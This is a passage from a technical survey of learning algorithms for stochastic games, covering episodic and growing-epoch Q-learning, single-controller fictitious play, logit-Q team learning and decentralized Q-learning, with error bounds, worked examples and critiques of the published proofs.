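Sayin (2023) states in *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* that the growing-epoch scheme also converges in two-player zero-sum and identical-interest games where both players influence the transitions, if they have the same discount factor. At distance 0, the limiting values are exactly opposite or exactly equal because players leave the bonus out of them. With equal discount factors, the stage games at distance 1 are then also exactly zero-sum or identical-interest, and by induction so are those at every greater distance. If the players discount differently and share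 control of a state, neither this argument nor strategic equivalence applies in general.

Identical-interest states need more care than zero-sum ones, because their stage games can have several Nash distributions. If the beliefs drifted among them forever, the values passed back to earlier stages might never converge. Sayin therefore requires enough smoothing to keep the Nash distributions isolated, but the theorem gives no threshold for τ.

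A high temperature can guarantee this by leaving only one Nash distribution, but that distribution may give low payoffs. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. At temperatures of 0.5 or more, the only Nash distribution has both players tossing a coin, so they match half the time. At τ = 0.1 there are three, and in two of them the players match more than 99.9% of the time. Those three are also isolated, so raising the temperature in this game would bring no benefit and could lower the players' payoffs.

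### What convergence at each distance means

Players have a different strategy at each distance, and the theorem doesn't say whether these strategies become similar as the distance grows. In zero-sum games with equal discount factors, their values do. Each step backwards is then a round of Shapley's value iteration with an error of at most τ log n, where n is the larger number of actions. If V is the largest absolute equilibrium value of any state, the limiting values at distance d are within

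γ^(d+1) V + τ log n/(1 − γ)

of the equilibrium values. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the part of this error that comes from ignoring later epochs is below 0.1 at distances of 43 or more. Only the last 43 stages of an epoch have a larger error from this source, and they make up a shrinking share of play as the epochs grow.

No comparable result holds in identical-interest games. Players learn separately for each number of remaining stages, so they may settle on left with three stages to go and on right with four. Both choices can be part of an equilibrium of the finite game, and longer epochs don't remove the difference.

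The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and growing epochs make learning slow even if convergence is fast when measured in visits. Epochs 1 to T take T(T + 1)/2 stages, so a million stages contain only 1,413 complete epochs. The players are at any given distance at most once per epoch. If they visit five states equally often, they play each stage game at short distances about 280 times. Players with stationary strategies would have played 200,000 rounds in each state.

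### States that never come up at some distances

The backward argument requires players to keep returning to every state at every distance from the end of an epoch. Sayin assumes that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other. Smoothing gives every action a positive probability, so play returns to every state infinitely often. But this doesn't guarantee that a particular state keeps occurring at the last stage of an epoch.

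The difficulty arises when the game cycles through groups of states. Sayin argues that making each epoch one stage longer than the one before solves the problem. This works for a cycle of two groups but not for a cycle of three. Suppose the game always moves from A to B to C and back to A, starting at A. The first six epochs end in A, C, C, A, C and C, and the pattern repeats forever. No epoch ends in B, because the number of stages completed by the end of an epoch, T(T + 1)/2, never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The players therefore never update their beliefs for state B at distance 0, so those beliefs can't converge to an equilibrium.

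This gap in the proof matters little. If the players never reach B at distance 0, they never reach A at distance 1 either, and the values they use all belong to pairs of states and distances that occur in play. Their play still converges at each distance. The problem doesn't arise if the game has no cycles of this kind, or if the number of groups in the cycle is a power of two.

### Untrained play at the start of every epoch

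At substage l of epoch t, the players have met the current stage game at most l − 1 times before. The distance there is d = t − l, which first appeared at the opening stage of epoch d + 1. It came up once in each epoch from d + 1 to t − 1, and that makes

(t − 1) − d = (t − 1) − (t − l) = l − 1

earlier occasions. On some of them the game may have been in a different state, so l − 1 is an upper limit.

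At the first stage of every epoch, then, players have no experience of the stage game. They reply to a uniform belief and consider only immediate rewards, however many epochs they have already played. Suppose a single player faces the earlier choice between an immediate reward of 2 and an unrewarded move to a state whose discounted value is 4.5. With τ = 0.5, she takes the immediate reward with probability 0.98 at the start of every epoch.

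Players have at most one observation of the stage game at the second stage, and at most nine at the tenth. As the epochs grow, the share of all play made up by these early stages tends to zero. But a player who discounts from the start of an epoch still gives them the most weight. With γ = 0.9, the first ten stages carry 65% of the total weight in her discounted sum.

The convergence theorem applies at each fixed distance from the end of an epoch as the epochs grow. At a fixed position from the start, the distance from the end grows with the epoch, so the players face a new stage game each time. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that players who look ahead from the start of a late epoch are close to equilibrium.

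When a new distance appears, players might do better to start with beliefs and payoff estimates copied from the next shorter distance, where the game is almost the same if many stages remain. The convergence proof would still hold because it doesn't depend on the starting estimates. In zero-sum games with equal discount factors, the values change little from one long distance to the next, so the opening stages should then be much closer to equilibrium. The gain is less certain in identical-interest games, but copying would at least encourage players to coordinate in the same way at neighbouring distances.

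### Stationary strategies with one controller

An earlier result from the same year also assumes a single controller, but gets stationary strategies. *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022) proved that two-timescale fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games and in identical-interest games with any number of players, if one player controls the transitions in every state. The players use exact best responses and share one discount factor. Each player values states by the payoff she expects from her own best response, as in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*.

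The difficult case is identical interests, because players who value states separately may disagree about which joint action is best. In an earlier example, player 1 valued moving on at 0.81 and player 2 at 0.45, while both could take 0.6 by stopping. If player 1 alone decides whether they move on, player 2's valuation has no effect. More generally, if all players start from the same payoff estimates, a non-controller's estimates differ from the controller's only by a term that depends on the controller's action. A non-controller who moves towards her own best response therefore raises the stage-game payoff by the same amount in the controller's estimates as in her own.

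This restores quasi-monotonicity. Sayin and colleagues prove a stage-by-stage counterpart of Baudin and Laraki's bound for the controller's payoff estimates. The errors in this bound have a finite sum, so the estimates converge.

The proof uses equal initial estimates. Sayin and colleagues remark that the effect of unequal ones fades fast enough not to matter, but this depends on the step sizes. With α_k = (k + 1)^(−0.51) and β_k = 1/(k + 1), the resulting errors have a finite sum. With α_k close to 1/k and β_k close to 1/(k log k), which the theorem also allows, the mismatch shrinks only like 1/log k and the sum of the errors diverges, so the argument no longer works.

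The theorem also states that the beliefs converge to a single stationary equilibrium. For identical-interest games, the proof shows only that the beliefs approach a connected set of equilibria with the same payoff. For instance, if all actions always give the same payoff, every strategy is a best response, and players can switch between long runs of each action so that the beliefs never converge.

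The table compares this scheme with growing epochs.

| | Growing epochs | One controller throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Smoothed best response | Exact best response |
| Controller | Can differ between states | Same player in every state |
| Rewards | Zero-sum in some states and identical in others, if there are two players | Zero-sum in all states or identical in all |
| Discount factors | Can differ | Equal |
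| Value updates | Need not be slow | Slower than beliefs |
| Updates at each stage | Current state and distance | Every state |
| Limit | Nash distribution of a finite game at each distance | Stationary Nash equilibrium |

Some of these differences matter less than they appear to. In identical-interest games, the single-controller scheme also converges when values and beliefs use the same step size. Requiring equal discount factors also restricts the result little. A player who controls no state can't influence the future, so her best response maximizes her immediate reward in each state. If her payoff estimates start at zero, her discount factor never affects her choices, and play proceeds as if both players had the controller's discount factor. Unequal discount factors matter only when each player controls some of the states.

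Growing epochs also have their clearest advantage here. If control passes between players who discount differently, each stage game may still be equivalent to a zero-sum game, but the stochastic game as a whole is not zero-sum. Shapley's contraction argument then doesn't apply, and the values in a stationary scheme are not guaranteed to converge in general. The backward argument doesn't need that guarantee because it calculates each set of values from the previous set and never has to find a fixed point.

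In the single-controller scheme, players act and learn in every state at every stage, so no state goes unvisited. Sayin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scheme more like a method of computation than a description of play. They leave open whether it converges in identical-interest games when players update only the current state and don't know the transition probabilities, both of which the scheme with growing epochs already allows.

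However, growing epochs rely on smoothing in a way that the single-controller scheme does not. Exact best responses can cope with stage-game payoffs that converge gradually, as Sayin and colleagues show, but players might stop visiting some states, or a non-controller's value might never settle. Suppose player 1 is indifferent between two actions, one leading to a state worth 5 to player 2 and the other to a state worth 0. Under exact best responses, player 1 can choose either action as often as she likes, so player 2's value of the current state can keep changing. A logit player chooses each action half the time, which fixes player 2's value and lets learning proceed at the stage before.

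## Q-learning with smoothed responses in episodes of fixed length

When epochs grow, each one starts farther from its end than any earlier epoch did, so players begin it untrained. A later scheme, from Sayin's *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (2023, revised 2024), avoids this by dividing play into episodes with a fixed length of M stages. The same M positions recur in every episode, so players keep improving at all of them. They also need less information, since each player sees only the state and her own actions and rewards. However, the equilibrium is only approximate, with an error that depends on M.

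The players divide play into episodes only for their own bookkeeping, so when an episode ends, play continues from the current state. In *Decentralized Learning for Stochastic Games*, the first version of the paper, Sayin (2023) motivates the fixed length with routines that already repeat, such as people's weekly habits or businesses' annual plans.

### Episodic equilibrium

Let m denote the substage, which runs from 0 to M − 1. Two episodic strategies form an episodic equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to any other strategy, including one that depends on the whole history.

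Sayin shows that an equilibrium of this kind always exists in discounted games by treating each pair (s, m) as a single state of a larger game. This game moves from (s, m) to (s′, m + 1), and from the last substage back to some (s′, 0). A stationary strategy in the larger game is an episodic strategy in the original one, so Fink's existence theorem applies, even if the players have different discount factors.

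Every stationary equilibrium is also an episodic equilibrium, but a game can also have episodic equilibria that are not stationary. Suppose a game has one state, and both players earn 1 if they show the same side of a coin. With M = 2, they can show heads at the first substage of every episode and tails at the second.

Like Leslie and colleagues, Sayin scales discounted payoffs by 1 − γ, and the error bounds below use this scale. On this scale, the time-averaged payoff corresponds to γ = 1.

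### The learning rule

Episodic individual Q-learning applies Leslie and Collins's rule for repeated games separately to each pair of state and substage. For every pair (s, m), a player keeps a number q(s, m, a) for each of her own actions, a value v(s, m) and a count c of earlier visits. When the game is in state s at substage m, she goes through five steps:

1. She draws an action a from the logit response μ to the numbers q(s, m, ·), at a fixed temperature τ.
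2. She records the expected value of this response, v(s, m) = Σ μ(a) q(s, m, a).
3. She receives the reward r, sees the next state s′ and computes a target g. This is r + γ v(s′, m + 1) at every substage except the last, where it is r alone.
4. She moves her estimate for the action she played towards the target: q(s, m, a) ← q(s, m, a) + min{1, α_c/μ(a)} (g − q(s, m, a)).
5. She goes on to substage m + 1, or back to substage 0 if the episode is over.

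The scheme differs from ordinary Q-learning in the larger game only in its target at the last substage, which omits the value of the next episode's first state. If the target included that value, the value at the last substage would depend on the value at the first, the first on the second, and so on back to the last. Omitting it breaks this loop, so the players can learn the values backwards from the last substage.

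The pseudocode in the first version drops the future value one stage too early, at the second-to-last substage. This is harmless because it only shifts where an episode begins.

The values don't have to move more slowly than the Q-values, so the players need only one sequence of step sizes α_c, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. Decentralized Q-learning, which keeps stationary strategies, needs two sequences. The chain also lets the players learn time-averaged payoffs. With γ = 1, the target is an estimate of the finite total reward in the rest of the episode. The stationary schemes for zero-sum games rely on Shapley's contraction, which requires γ below 1.

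### What ignoring the next episode costs

Suppose a single player runs a machine. While it works, she can maintain it and earn 0.9, or neglect it and earn 1, but then it breaks. A broken machine earns her 0 if she repairs it and 0.1 if she leaves it broken. Her best long-run plan is to maintain it at every stage, for an average of 0.9.

With episodes of M ≥ 3 stages and almost no smoothing, she maintains the machine until the last stage and then neglects it, because later payoffs don't count. The next episode begins with a broken machine, so she spends its first stage on the repair. She earns 0 + 0.9(M − 2) + 1 = 0.9M − 0.8 in each of these episodes and loses an average of 0.8/M per stage, or 0.04 when M = 20.

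The same reasoning gives the general bound. Let w(s) be a player's expected total discounted payoff over one episode that starts in state s, when everyone uses the learned strategies. Let δ be the difference between the largest and smallest w(s). For the machine, δ = 0.9, because a player who starts with a broken machine loses only the first stage's earnings.

Consider first what the player could gain within a single episode. At each substage, her logit response falls short of her best action by at most τ log|A|, where |A| is the number of her actions. No deviation can therefore raise her total for the episode by more than

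η = τ log|A| (1 + γ + … + γ^(M−1)).

Over many episodes, a deviation has one further advantage. The player can steer the game so that later episodes begin in better states, which is worth at most δ in each of them. The first episode's starting state is already given. Later episodes carry the weights γ^M, γ^(2M) and so on, so the total gain is at most

η/(1 − γ^M) + δ γ^M/(1 − γ^M).

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives Sayin's bound for discounted payoffs,

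ε = δ (1 − γ)γ^M/(1 − γ^M) + τ log|A|.

For time-averaged payoffs, the player gains at most δ + Mτ log|A| in each episode. Dividing by M gives

ε = δ/M + τ log|A|.

For the machine, the part that comes from ignoring the next episode is 0.9/M, only slightly more than the true loss of 0.8/M.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, |w(s)| is at most (1 − γ^M)/(1 − γ). The first term of the discounted bound is then at most 2γ^M for any game. The table compares this limit with the smoothing term for γ = 0.9, five actions and τ = 0.05.

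| Episode length M | Ignoring later episodes (at most) | Smoothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.697 | 0.080 | 0.778 |
| 20 | 0.243 | 0.080 | 0.324 |
| 31 | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.157 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.091 |

From M = 31 on, smoothing is the larger source of error, and longer episodes can't bring the total error below 0.080. More patient players need longer episodes, and at γ = 0.99 smoothing becomes the larger source of error only from M = 320.

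The bound 2γ^M can be very loose. For the machine with γ = 0.9 and M = 20, the player could gain 0.011 by always maintaining it. The formula with the true δ gives 0.012, whereas 2γ^M is 0.243. Sayin points out that δ is zero in symmetric zero-sum games, so even the shortest episodes cause no loss. For example, if the players face rock-paper-scissors in every state, with different stakes in each, every state has value zero and they lose nothing by ignoring the future.

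### When longer episodes don't help

The first version of the paper makes two stronger statements about δ itself. One is that, with discounting, δ is at most 2γ^M times the largest reward. The other is that δ goes to zero as M grows in irreducible games with time-averaged payoffs, because the value of such a game doesn't depend on where it starts.

A two-state game is a counterexample to both claims. The reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the next state is always equally likely to be either. The starting state affects only the first reward, so δ = 1 for every M and every discount factor. The error bounds still hold because the factor multiplying δ shrinks in both cases. In particular, δ/M goes to zero even though δ stays at 1.

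δ/M vanishes as M grows if the starting state soon stops affecting play. Suppose two copies of the game begin an episode in different states and, whatever the players do, can be coupled so that they reach the same state with probability at least κ at each stage. The copies then stay in different states for at most 1/κ stages on average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, δ is therefore at most 2/κ for every M. With κ = 0.1 and episodes of 1,000 stages, δ/M is at most 0.02.

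The convergence theorem makes a weaker assumption, that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other. Under this assumption, the error in time-averaged games may never shrink. One example is a zero-sum game with two states. In state A, player 2 pays player 1 one unit at every stage, and player 1 decides whether to stay or move to B. In state B, nobody pays anything, and player 2 decides whether to stay or move to A.

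At a low temperature, player 1 almost always stays in A and player 2 almost always stays in B, except at the last substage. There the choice has no effect on the rest of the episode, so a logit player moves with probability one half. The game therefore changes state between episodes about half the time, and player 1 earns about 1/2 per stage on average. If she deviated by always staying in A, the game would eventually reach A and remain there, and she would earn 1 per stage, a gain of about 1/2 however long the episodes are.

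In this game δ is close to M, so the bound correctly does not shrink. But both versions of the paper say that the approximation error for time-averaged payoffs decays as the episode length grows, which requires a stronger condition on the transitions. Discounted payoffs don't require this condition, because later episodes lose their weight as M grows.

### Which games the theorem covers

The revised theorem applies to two-player games of three kinds:

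- Zero-sum games in which both players have the same discount factor.
- Identical-interest games in which both players have the same discount factor.
- Games in which one player controls the transitions in each state and the rewards in each state form either a zero-sum game or a potential game. The discount factors can differ, and one player can even maximize a discounted payoff while the other maximizes a time average.

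The third class, like the growing-epoch scheme, relies on strategic equivalence, but it allows potential games, whereas that scheme's theorem required identical rewards. The introduction to the first version also allowed different objectives in the first two classes, but the revision requires equal discount factors in those classes. To see why, let v be player 1's value of the next state at the last substage of a zero-sum game. One stage earlier, the players' payoffs are r + γ₁E[v] and −r − γ₂E[v], which sum to (γ₁ − γ₂)E[v]. If both players influence the transitions, this sum depends on both their actions, and adding terms that leave incentives unchanged cannot in general remove it.

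In all three classes, the players' Q-values and values converge with probability one to a Nash distribution of the game with M stages. The logit response changes continuously with the Q-values, so the players' current strategies also converge. The theorem for decentralized Q-learning covers only averages of past responses.

A player can also use the rule against an opponent who isn't learning. Sayin shows that if the opponent follows a fixed episodic strategy that gives every action positive probability, the player's responses come within the same error bound of the best she could do. This result requires no restriction on the rewards, because she is the only one making decisions. However, the opponent's strategy must repeat with the player's episode length, so a player with M = 10 cannot represent a pattern that repeats every seven stages.

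Learning from one's own rewards has a further problem when there are more than two players. Suppose player 1 earns 1 only if players 2 and 3 both show heads, and those two switch between heads and tails together. Each shows heads half the time, so if player 1 formed separate beliefs about them, she would expect 1/4, but her rewards actually average 1/2. Her Q-values then don't correspond to any pair of separate beliefs, and the proof that she behaves like a player with beliefs fails. The first version avoids this by assuming that each player's reward is a sum of terms that each involve only one other player.

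That version also introduces additive-reward product games. Each player controls only her own local state, and her reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's local state and on all players' actions. Sayin gives the example of players on a network who care about their own results and their neighbours'. If only one player has more than one local state, the game has a single controller.

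The revised theorem no longer includes this class. One difficulty is that future values need not split into separate terms as the rewards do. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails in a zero-sum game. Player 1 earns 1 for two heads if her local state is "on", and 1 for two tails if player 2's local state is "on". If only one local state is on, player 2 can avoid the combination that rewards player 1, so the value is 0. If both are on, player 1 earns 1 whenever the choices match, so the value is 1/2. The value of the next state then depends on both players' actions together and can't be written as a sum of their separate effects.

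### Equilibria that episodes can't reach

The error bound shows that an equilibrium of the M-stage game is nearly an equilibrium of the infinite game, but it doesn't imply that every equilibrium of the infinite game has a counterpart in the M-stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and the other earns 0. This is a potential game with one state, so the theorem applies, and at low temperatures the players learn to defect at every substage.

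Patient players could do better in the infinite game by cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. Episodic strategies can't carry out this threat because they don't depend on past actions. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) gives an example in which the equilibrium payoffs of the finite and infinite games differ by a constant amount, no matter how many stages the finite game has. Longer episodes reduce what one player can gain by deviating alone, but they don't close this kind of gap.

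Episodes have also led to results for games with arbitrary rewards, under weaker requirements. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) restart every episode from the same state. Their players learn independently and approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint strategies from which no player can gain by committing to another strategy before the draw. The mixture of all their past strategies may not be close to a Nash equilibrium.

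If each player learns the exact value of all her actions after every episode, the error after T episodes of H stages is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). With H = 31, reducing this bound tenfold takes about 2 × 10³¹ times as many episodes. With discounting, the necessary H grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the accuracy but more slowly than an exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove, under a conjecture about how hard Nash equilibria are to compute, that no independent learning method can achieve high accuracy in polynomial time in all such games.

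### Learning the chain from noisy rewards

The proof works backwards from the last substage, as it does for growing epochs, but the players' targets are no longer exact expectations. Each target contains one randomly drawn next state and the effect of an action the player didn't see. The values of the next substage are also still changing.

To deal with these problems, Sayin first proves a result about a repeated game with changing payoffs. Each time the game is played, an extra player called Nature, who has no goals, makes an independent random draw that determines the next state. If the values at substage m + 1 converge, the payoffs at substage m also converge for every draw and every pair of actions. The players then in effect play the limiting game, except that their rewards contain sampling noise and an error that goes to zero.

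Every action keeps a minimum probability, so the cap on the step size no longer has any effect once the steps are small enough. From then on, the players come to behave as if they held beliefs about each other, as in the repeated games Leslie and Collins studied. If the limiting game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum or potential game, the Lyapunov functions of Hofbauer and Hopkins then show where play settles. Sayin applies this result to each substage in turn, from last to first.

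The result about changing payoffs assumes that the changes come from outside the game. In the scheme, however, the players' actions at one substage affect which states they learn about at the next. This shouldn't invalidate the proof, since the later values converge with probability one and the resulting error goes to zero whatever path the players took.

The theorem for fixed-length episodes has a small gap for potential and identical-interest games. Its proof seems to need enough smoothing to keep the Nash distributions isolated, but the theorem doesn't state such a condition, unlike the theorem for growing epochs.

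### How much practice players get

Fixed episodes give players much more experience with each stage game than growing epochs do. A million stages contain 32,258 complete episodes of 31 stages. If play divides evenly among five states, the players meet each pair of state and substage about 6,450 times, whether the substage is early or late. With growing epochs, they would meet each stage game near the end of an epoch about 280 times.

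However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and players may rarely try some actions. With rewards between −1 and 1, the Q-values at the last substage stay between −1 and 1 if they start there. For five actions and τ = 0.05, the logit rule can give an action a probability as low as about 10⁻¹⁸. At the first of 31 substages, where Q-values can reach ±9.6 with γ = 0.9, the guaranteed minimum probability is about 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

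With time-averaged payoffs, Q-values at the first substage can be as large as M. Lengthening the episodes to reduce δ/M therefore weakens the guarantee that players explore. They could raise the temperature to compensate, but that would increase the smoothing error.

### Reaching every state at every substage

Players can learn what to do in a state at a given substage only if the game keeps reaching that state at that substage. The revised paper ensures this by requiring that some sequence of actions lead from each state to every other, and that some state have a round trip whose length shares no factor greater than 1 with M. Repeating this round trip eventually brings the game back to the same state at each of the M substages. Smoothing gives every action positive probability, so the players keep making these trips.

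Suppose the game alternates between states A and B, starting in A. With M = 4, the players are always in A at substages 0 and 2 and in B at substages 1 and 3, so half of the eight combinations of state and substage never occur. The same happens for every even M, because the game returns to a state only after an even number of stages. With M = 3, the first episode visits A, B and A and the second visits B, A and B, so all six combinations occur.

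The second condition holds if M is a prime larger than the number of states, because every state then has a round trip shorter than M, and a prime shares no factor greater than 1 with any smaller positive integer. Sayin remarks that any prime M is enough, but the alternating game is a counterexample for M = 2, and a cycle of three states is one for M = 3.

As with growing epochs, this gap does little harm by itself because, if the first condition holds, no actions could produce the missing combinations from the starting state.

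### Blocks for finding the best equilibrium in a team

None of this helps players with identical interests choose the best equilibrium. Episodic Q-learning can still settle on left in the earlier example, where matching on the right gives both players a payoff of 2 and matching on the left gives them 1. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Unlu and Sayin, 2023) addresses this problem with a different kind of block. The blocks grow without limit, for example in proportion to t² for block t, and the players' behaviour doesn't depend on their position within a block. The table of stage-game payoffs, Q(s, a), stays fixed during a block, and a is now a joint action of the whole team.

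Within a block, the players follow log-linear learning. Each time the game visits a state, one randomly chosen player reconsiders her action. She assumes that the others will repeat what they last did there and draws a logit response to those actions. Everyone else repeats their last action there.

Over a long block, the fraction of visits in which the team plays each joint action approaches that action's probability under the logit response of a single decision-maker who controls the whole team and has payoffs Q(s, a). These fractions are stable because the team switches equally often in each direction between any two joint actions that differ in one player's choice. In the example, at τ = 0.1, the players choose right together more than 99.99% of the time in the long run.

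At the end of the block, the players update each state's value using either the average stage-game payoff during the block or the payoff of the joint action they played most often. They then compute the next block's payoffs by adding the discounted values of later states to the immediate rewards. This approximates value iteration for a single decision-maker, which converges to the best the team can achieve.

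Unlu and Sayin assume that every transition has positive probability under every joint action. Using averages then brings the Q-values within τ log|A|/(1 − γ) of the optimal ones, where |A| is the number of joint actions and the rewards are unscaled. If the most frequent joint action is used instead, the Q-values converge to the optimal values exactly, even at a fixed temperature, because occasional exploratory moves don't affect which joint action is most common in a long enough block.

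The necessary blocks can be extremely long. To leave the inferior equilibrium in the example, one player must first choose right while the other still chooses left, which lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The team needs about 44,000 visits on average to move to the better equilibrium at τ = 0.1, and about 5 × 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01.

The simulations used randomly generated games with five states, five players and five actions per player, with γ = 0.6 and temperature τ = 0.001. In 20 runs of each version, the value estimates approached the optimal values. The theoretical error for the averaging version is only 0.02. But at this temperature, the odds that a player accepts a loss of 0.05 are about e^(−50), so the runs can't have depended on players leaving equilibria where doing so meant a loss of at least 0.05.

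In a second version of the scheme, each player reconsiders independently with a small probability ω, so there is no need to pick one player at a time. Two players may then move at once, which disturbs the long-run fractions and adds an error that vanishes as ω goes to zero. With five players and ω = 0.01, at least two reconsider together in about one visit in 1,000, but nobody reconsiders in 95% of visits.

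Players still have to agree on when each block ends. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) removes this requirement by updating the Q-value of the current state and joint action after every stage. The step sizes must shrink faster than 1/c, for example like 1/(c log c), where c is the number of times the pair has occurred. Growing blocks remain only in the proof, where payoffs change so little within each block that the team plays almost as it would if they were fixed.

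This makes coordination easier but can make learning very slow. With steps of 1/(c log c), an error common to all Q-values shrinks only as (log c)^(−(1−γ)). At γ = 0.6, increasing the number of updates of each value from a thousand to a million reduces this error by only about 24%.

Donmez and colleagues also extend the result to games where one player controls all the transitions and her rewards serve as a potential for the other players' rewards. The players come close to maximizing the controller's payoff. No other player can gain more than the approximation error by deviating, but the outcome may be poor for them.

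## Schemes that hold strategies fixed between updates

Most of the schemes so far let players change their behaviour at every stage and then limit how much this disrupts the other players' learning. A more direct remedy is for every player to hold a stationary strategy fixed for a whole phase. Each player then faces a Markov decision process, a single-agent problem with fixed rewards and transition probabilities, and can learn a good reply with ordinary single-agent methods. Chen and colleagues' loops instead hold the values fixed while the strategies change.

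*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) traces the idea of holding strategies fixed between updates to Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who introduced it for repeated games in 2006. The approach works beyond zero-sum and identical-interest games, but it requires players to be patient, which may not suit them.

### The incentive to change sooner

Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar object in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* that such schemes keep strategies fixed "even when players may have incentive to change their actions". With γ = 0.9, for example, rewards more than 100 stages away make up less than 0.003% of a player's discounted total. If she finds a better reply early in a phase of 1,000 stages and waits for the phase to end before using it, she loses nearly all of the discounted gain.

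The scheme in question comes from *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015), which had already offered a partial defence of it. The paper adopts the viewpoint of "individual bounded rationality", in which players pursue their own objectives, even in the short term, using local information and reasonable algorithms. Because the players don't know that anyone else exists, each sees the game as a Markov decision process, which Q-learning is a sensible way to solve.

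This is a better justification for Q-learning than for holding strategies fixed between updates. A player who believes that her problem is stationary has no reason to postpone using what she has learned. Waiting mainly helps the other players, whose learning she would otherwise disturb, so it is a form of cooperation. The schemes are therefore easier to justify as designs for engineered systems, whose parts follow instructions, than as descriptions of self-interested players.

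### Exploration phases and pure strategies

Arslan and Yüksel also call their scheme decentralized Q-learning. Like the one by Sayin, Zhang and colleagues for zero-sum games, it is payoff-based, but here each player keeps a baseline strategy, which is pure, meaning that it assigns a single action to each state. At every stage she plays the baseline action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. Meanwhile she runs standard Q-learning,

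q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α_c [r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over her own actions a′, and c counts how often she has played a in state s during the current phase.

When the phase ends, each player checks whether the Q-value of her baseline action is within δ of the highest Q-value in every state. If it is, she keeps her strategy. If not, she keeps it with probability λ and otherwise switches to a randomly chosen pure strategy that passes the check. All players end their phases at the same time, and the next phase starts from whatever state the game has reached, without a restart.

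The probability λ, called inertia, stops players from always switching at the same time. Suppose two players want to show the same side of a coin but currently show different sides. Both learn that they should switch, but if both do, they still don't match. Without inertia, this could go on forever. With λ = 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance at each update that exactly one of them switches, and then they match.

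The scheme works in weakly acyclic games. In such a game, players can reach a pure equilibrium from any combination of pure strategies by some sequence of moves in which one player at a time switches to a best reply that improves her payoff. Best replies may cycle, but *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) explains that, roughly speaking, they can't get caught in a cycle with no way out. Weakly acyclic games include Markov potential games and games in which all players share the same rewards and discount factor. Matching pennies isn't weakly acyclic, because it has no pure equilibrium.

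Arslan and Yüksel proved three versions of their convergence theorem, all of which assume that some sequence of joint actions leads from each state to every other:

- If every phase is long enough, the baseline strategies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every sufficiently late phase. They may occasionally leave it and return.
- If the phase length grows without limit, this probability tends to one.
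- If it grows fast enough, the baseline strategies settle on a single equilibrium with probability one and never leave it.

The proof compares how often players enter and leave equilibrium. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that players outside equilibrium reach one within a fixed number of phases when their Q-values are accurate. Let e be the probability that somebody's Q-values mislead her during that time. The long-run probability of equilibrium is then at least about

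(1 − e)p / (e + (1 − e)p).

With p = 0.01 and e = 0.001, this is 0.91. Errors must be rare compared with p, and long phases make them so. If the phases keep growing, errors can become so rare that only finitely many occur, which gives the strongest version of the guarantee.

The theorem also requires the tolerance δ to be smaller than the smallest nonzero gap between two optimal Q-values of one player in the same state, over all pure strategies of the others. The exploration probability ρ must be small enough that exploration doesn't obscure this gap. Players can't calculate either limit without knowing the game. Because they never stop exploring, their actual play remains slightly random, and the theorem covers only their baseline strategies.

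In the simulated example, two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which the state indicates, with 70% reliability, whether both cooperated at the previous stage. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player earns −1. A stationary strategy can punish defection by conditioning on the state. If the players are patient, the game has two pure equilibria. In one, both cooperate after a signal of cooperation and defect otherwise; in the other, they always defect.

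Over 1,000 updates, the baseline strategies were at one of these equilibria 26% of the time with phases of 10 stages, 93% with 100 stages and 99.4% with 1,000 stages. The runs used δ = 0, which the theorem excludes, so the scheme seems to tolerate some violation of the theorem's conditions.

The rule does not favour the cooperative equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that even players with identical interests may reach an inferior equilibrium. Its scheme leads such teams to their best joint strategy by adding a memory of past performance and a random search over strategies.

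### Phases that don't line up

A common timetable is a strong requirement for players who are assumed not to know about each other. Yongacoglu and colleagues call this a "natural criticism" of the approach, and they relax the requirement by letting each player choose the lengths of her own phases, anywhere between T and RT stages for some fixed R. One player may therefore change strategy in the middle of another's phase, and the second player's Q-values then mix data from two different problems.

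When her opponent switches strategy, a player has to reduce the weight on her old data, and shrinking step sizes make this slow. If she averages her data equally and has made 1,000 observations before the switch, she needs another 1,000 before the new data carry half the weight. Yongacoglu and colleagues use a constant step size α instead. With α = 0.08, the weight on the old estimate falls below 2% after 50 updates, however long the player had been learning.

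Constant step sizes must be combined with inertia, because players could otherwise keep disturbing each other. Inertia gives the other players a positive probability of keeping their strategies while one player makes a useful switch. The proof groups the times at which players may revise their strategies into active periods, separated by quiet gaps of at least T/N stages, where N is the number of players. In each active period, no player has more than R + 1 opportunities to switch. If T is large, the quiet gaps give all players enough time to learn accurate Q-values for the strategies then in use.

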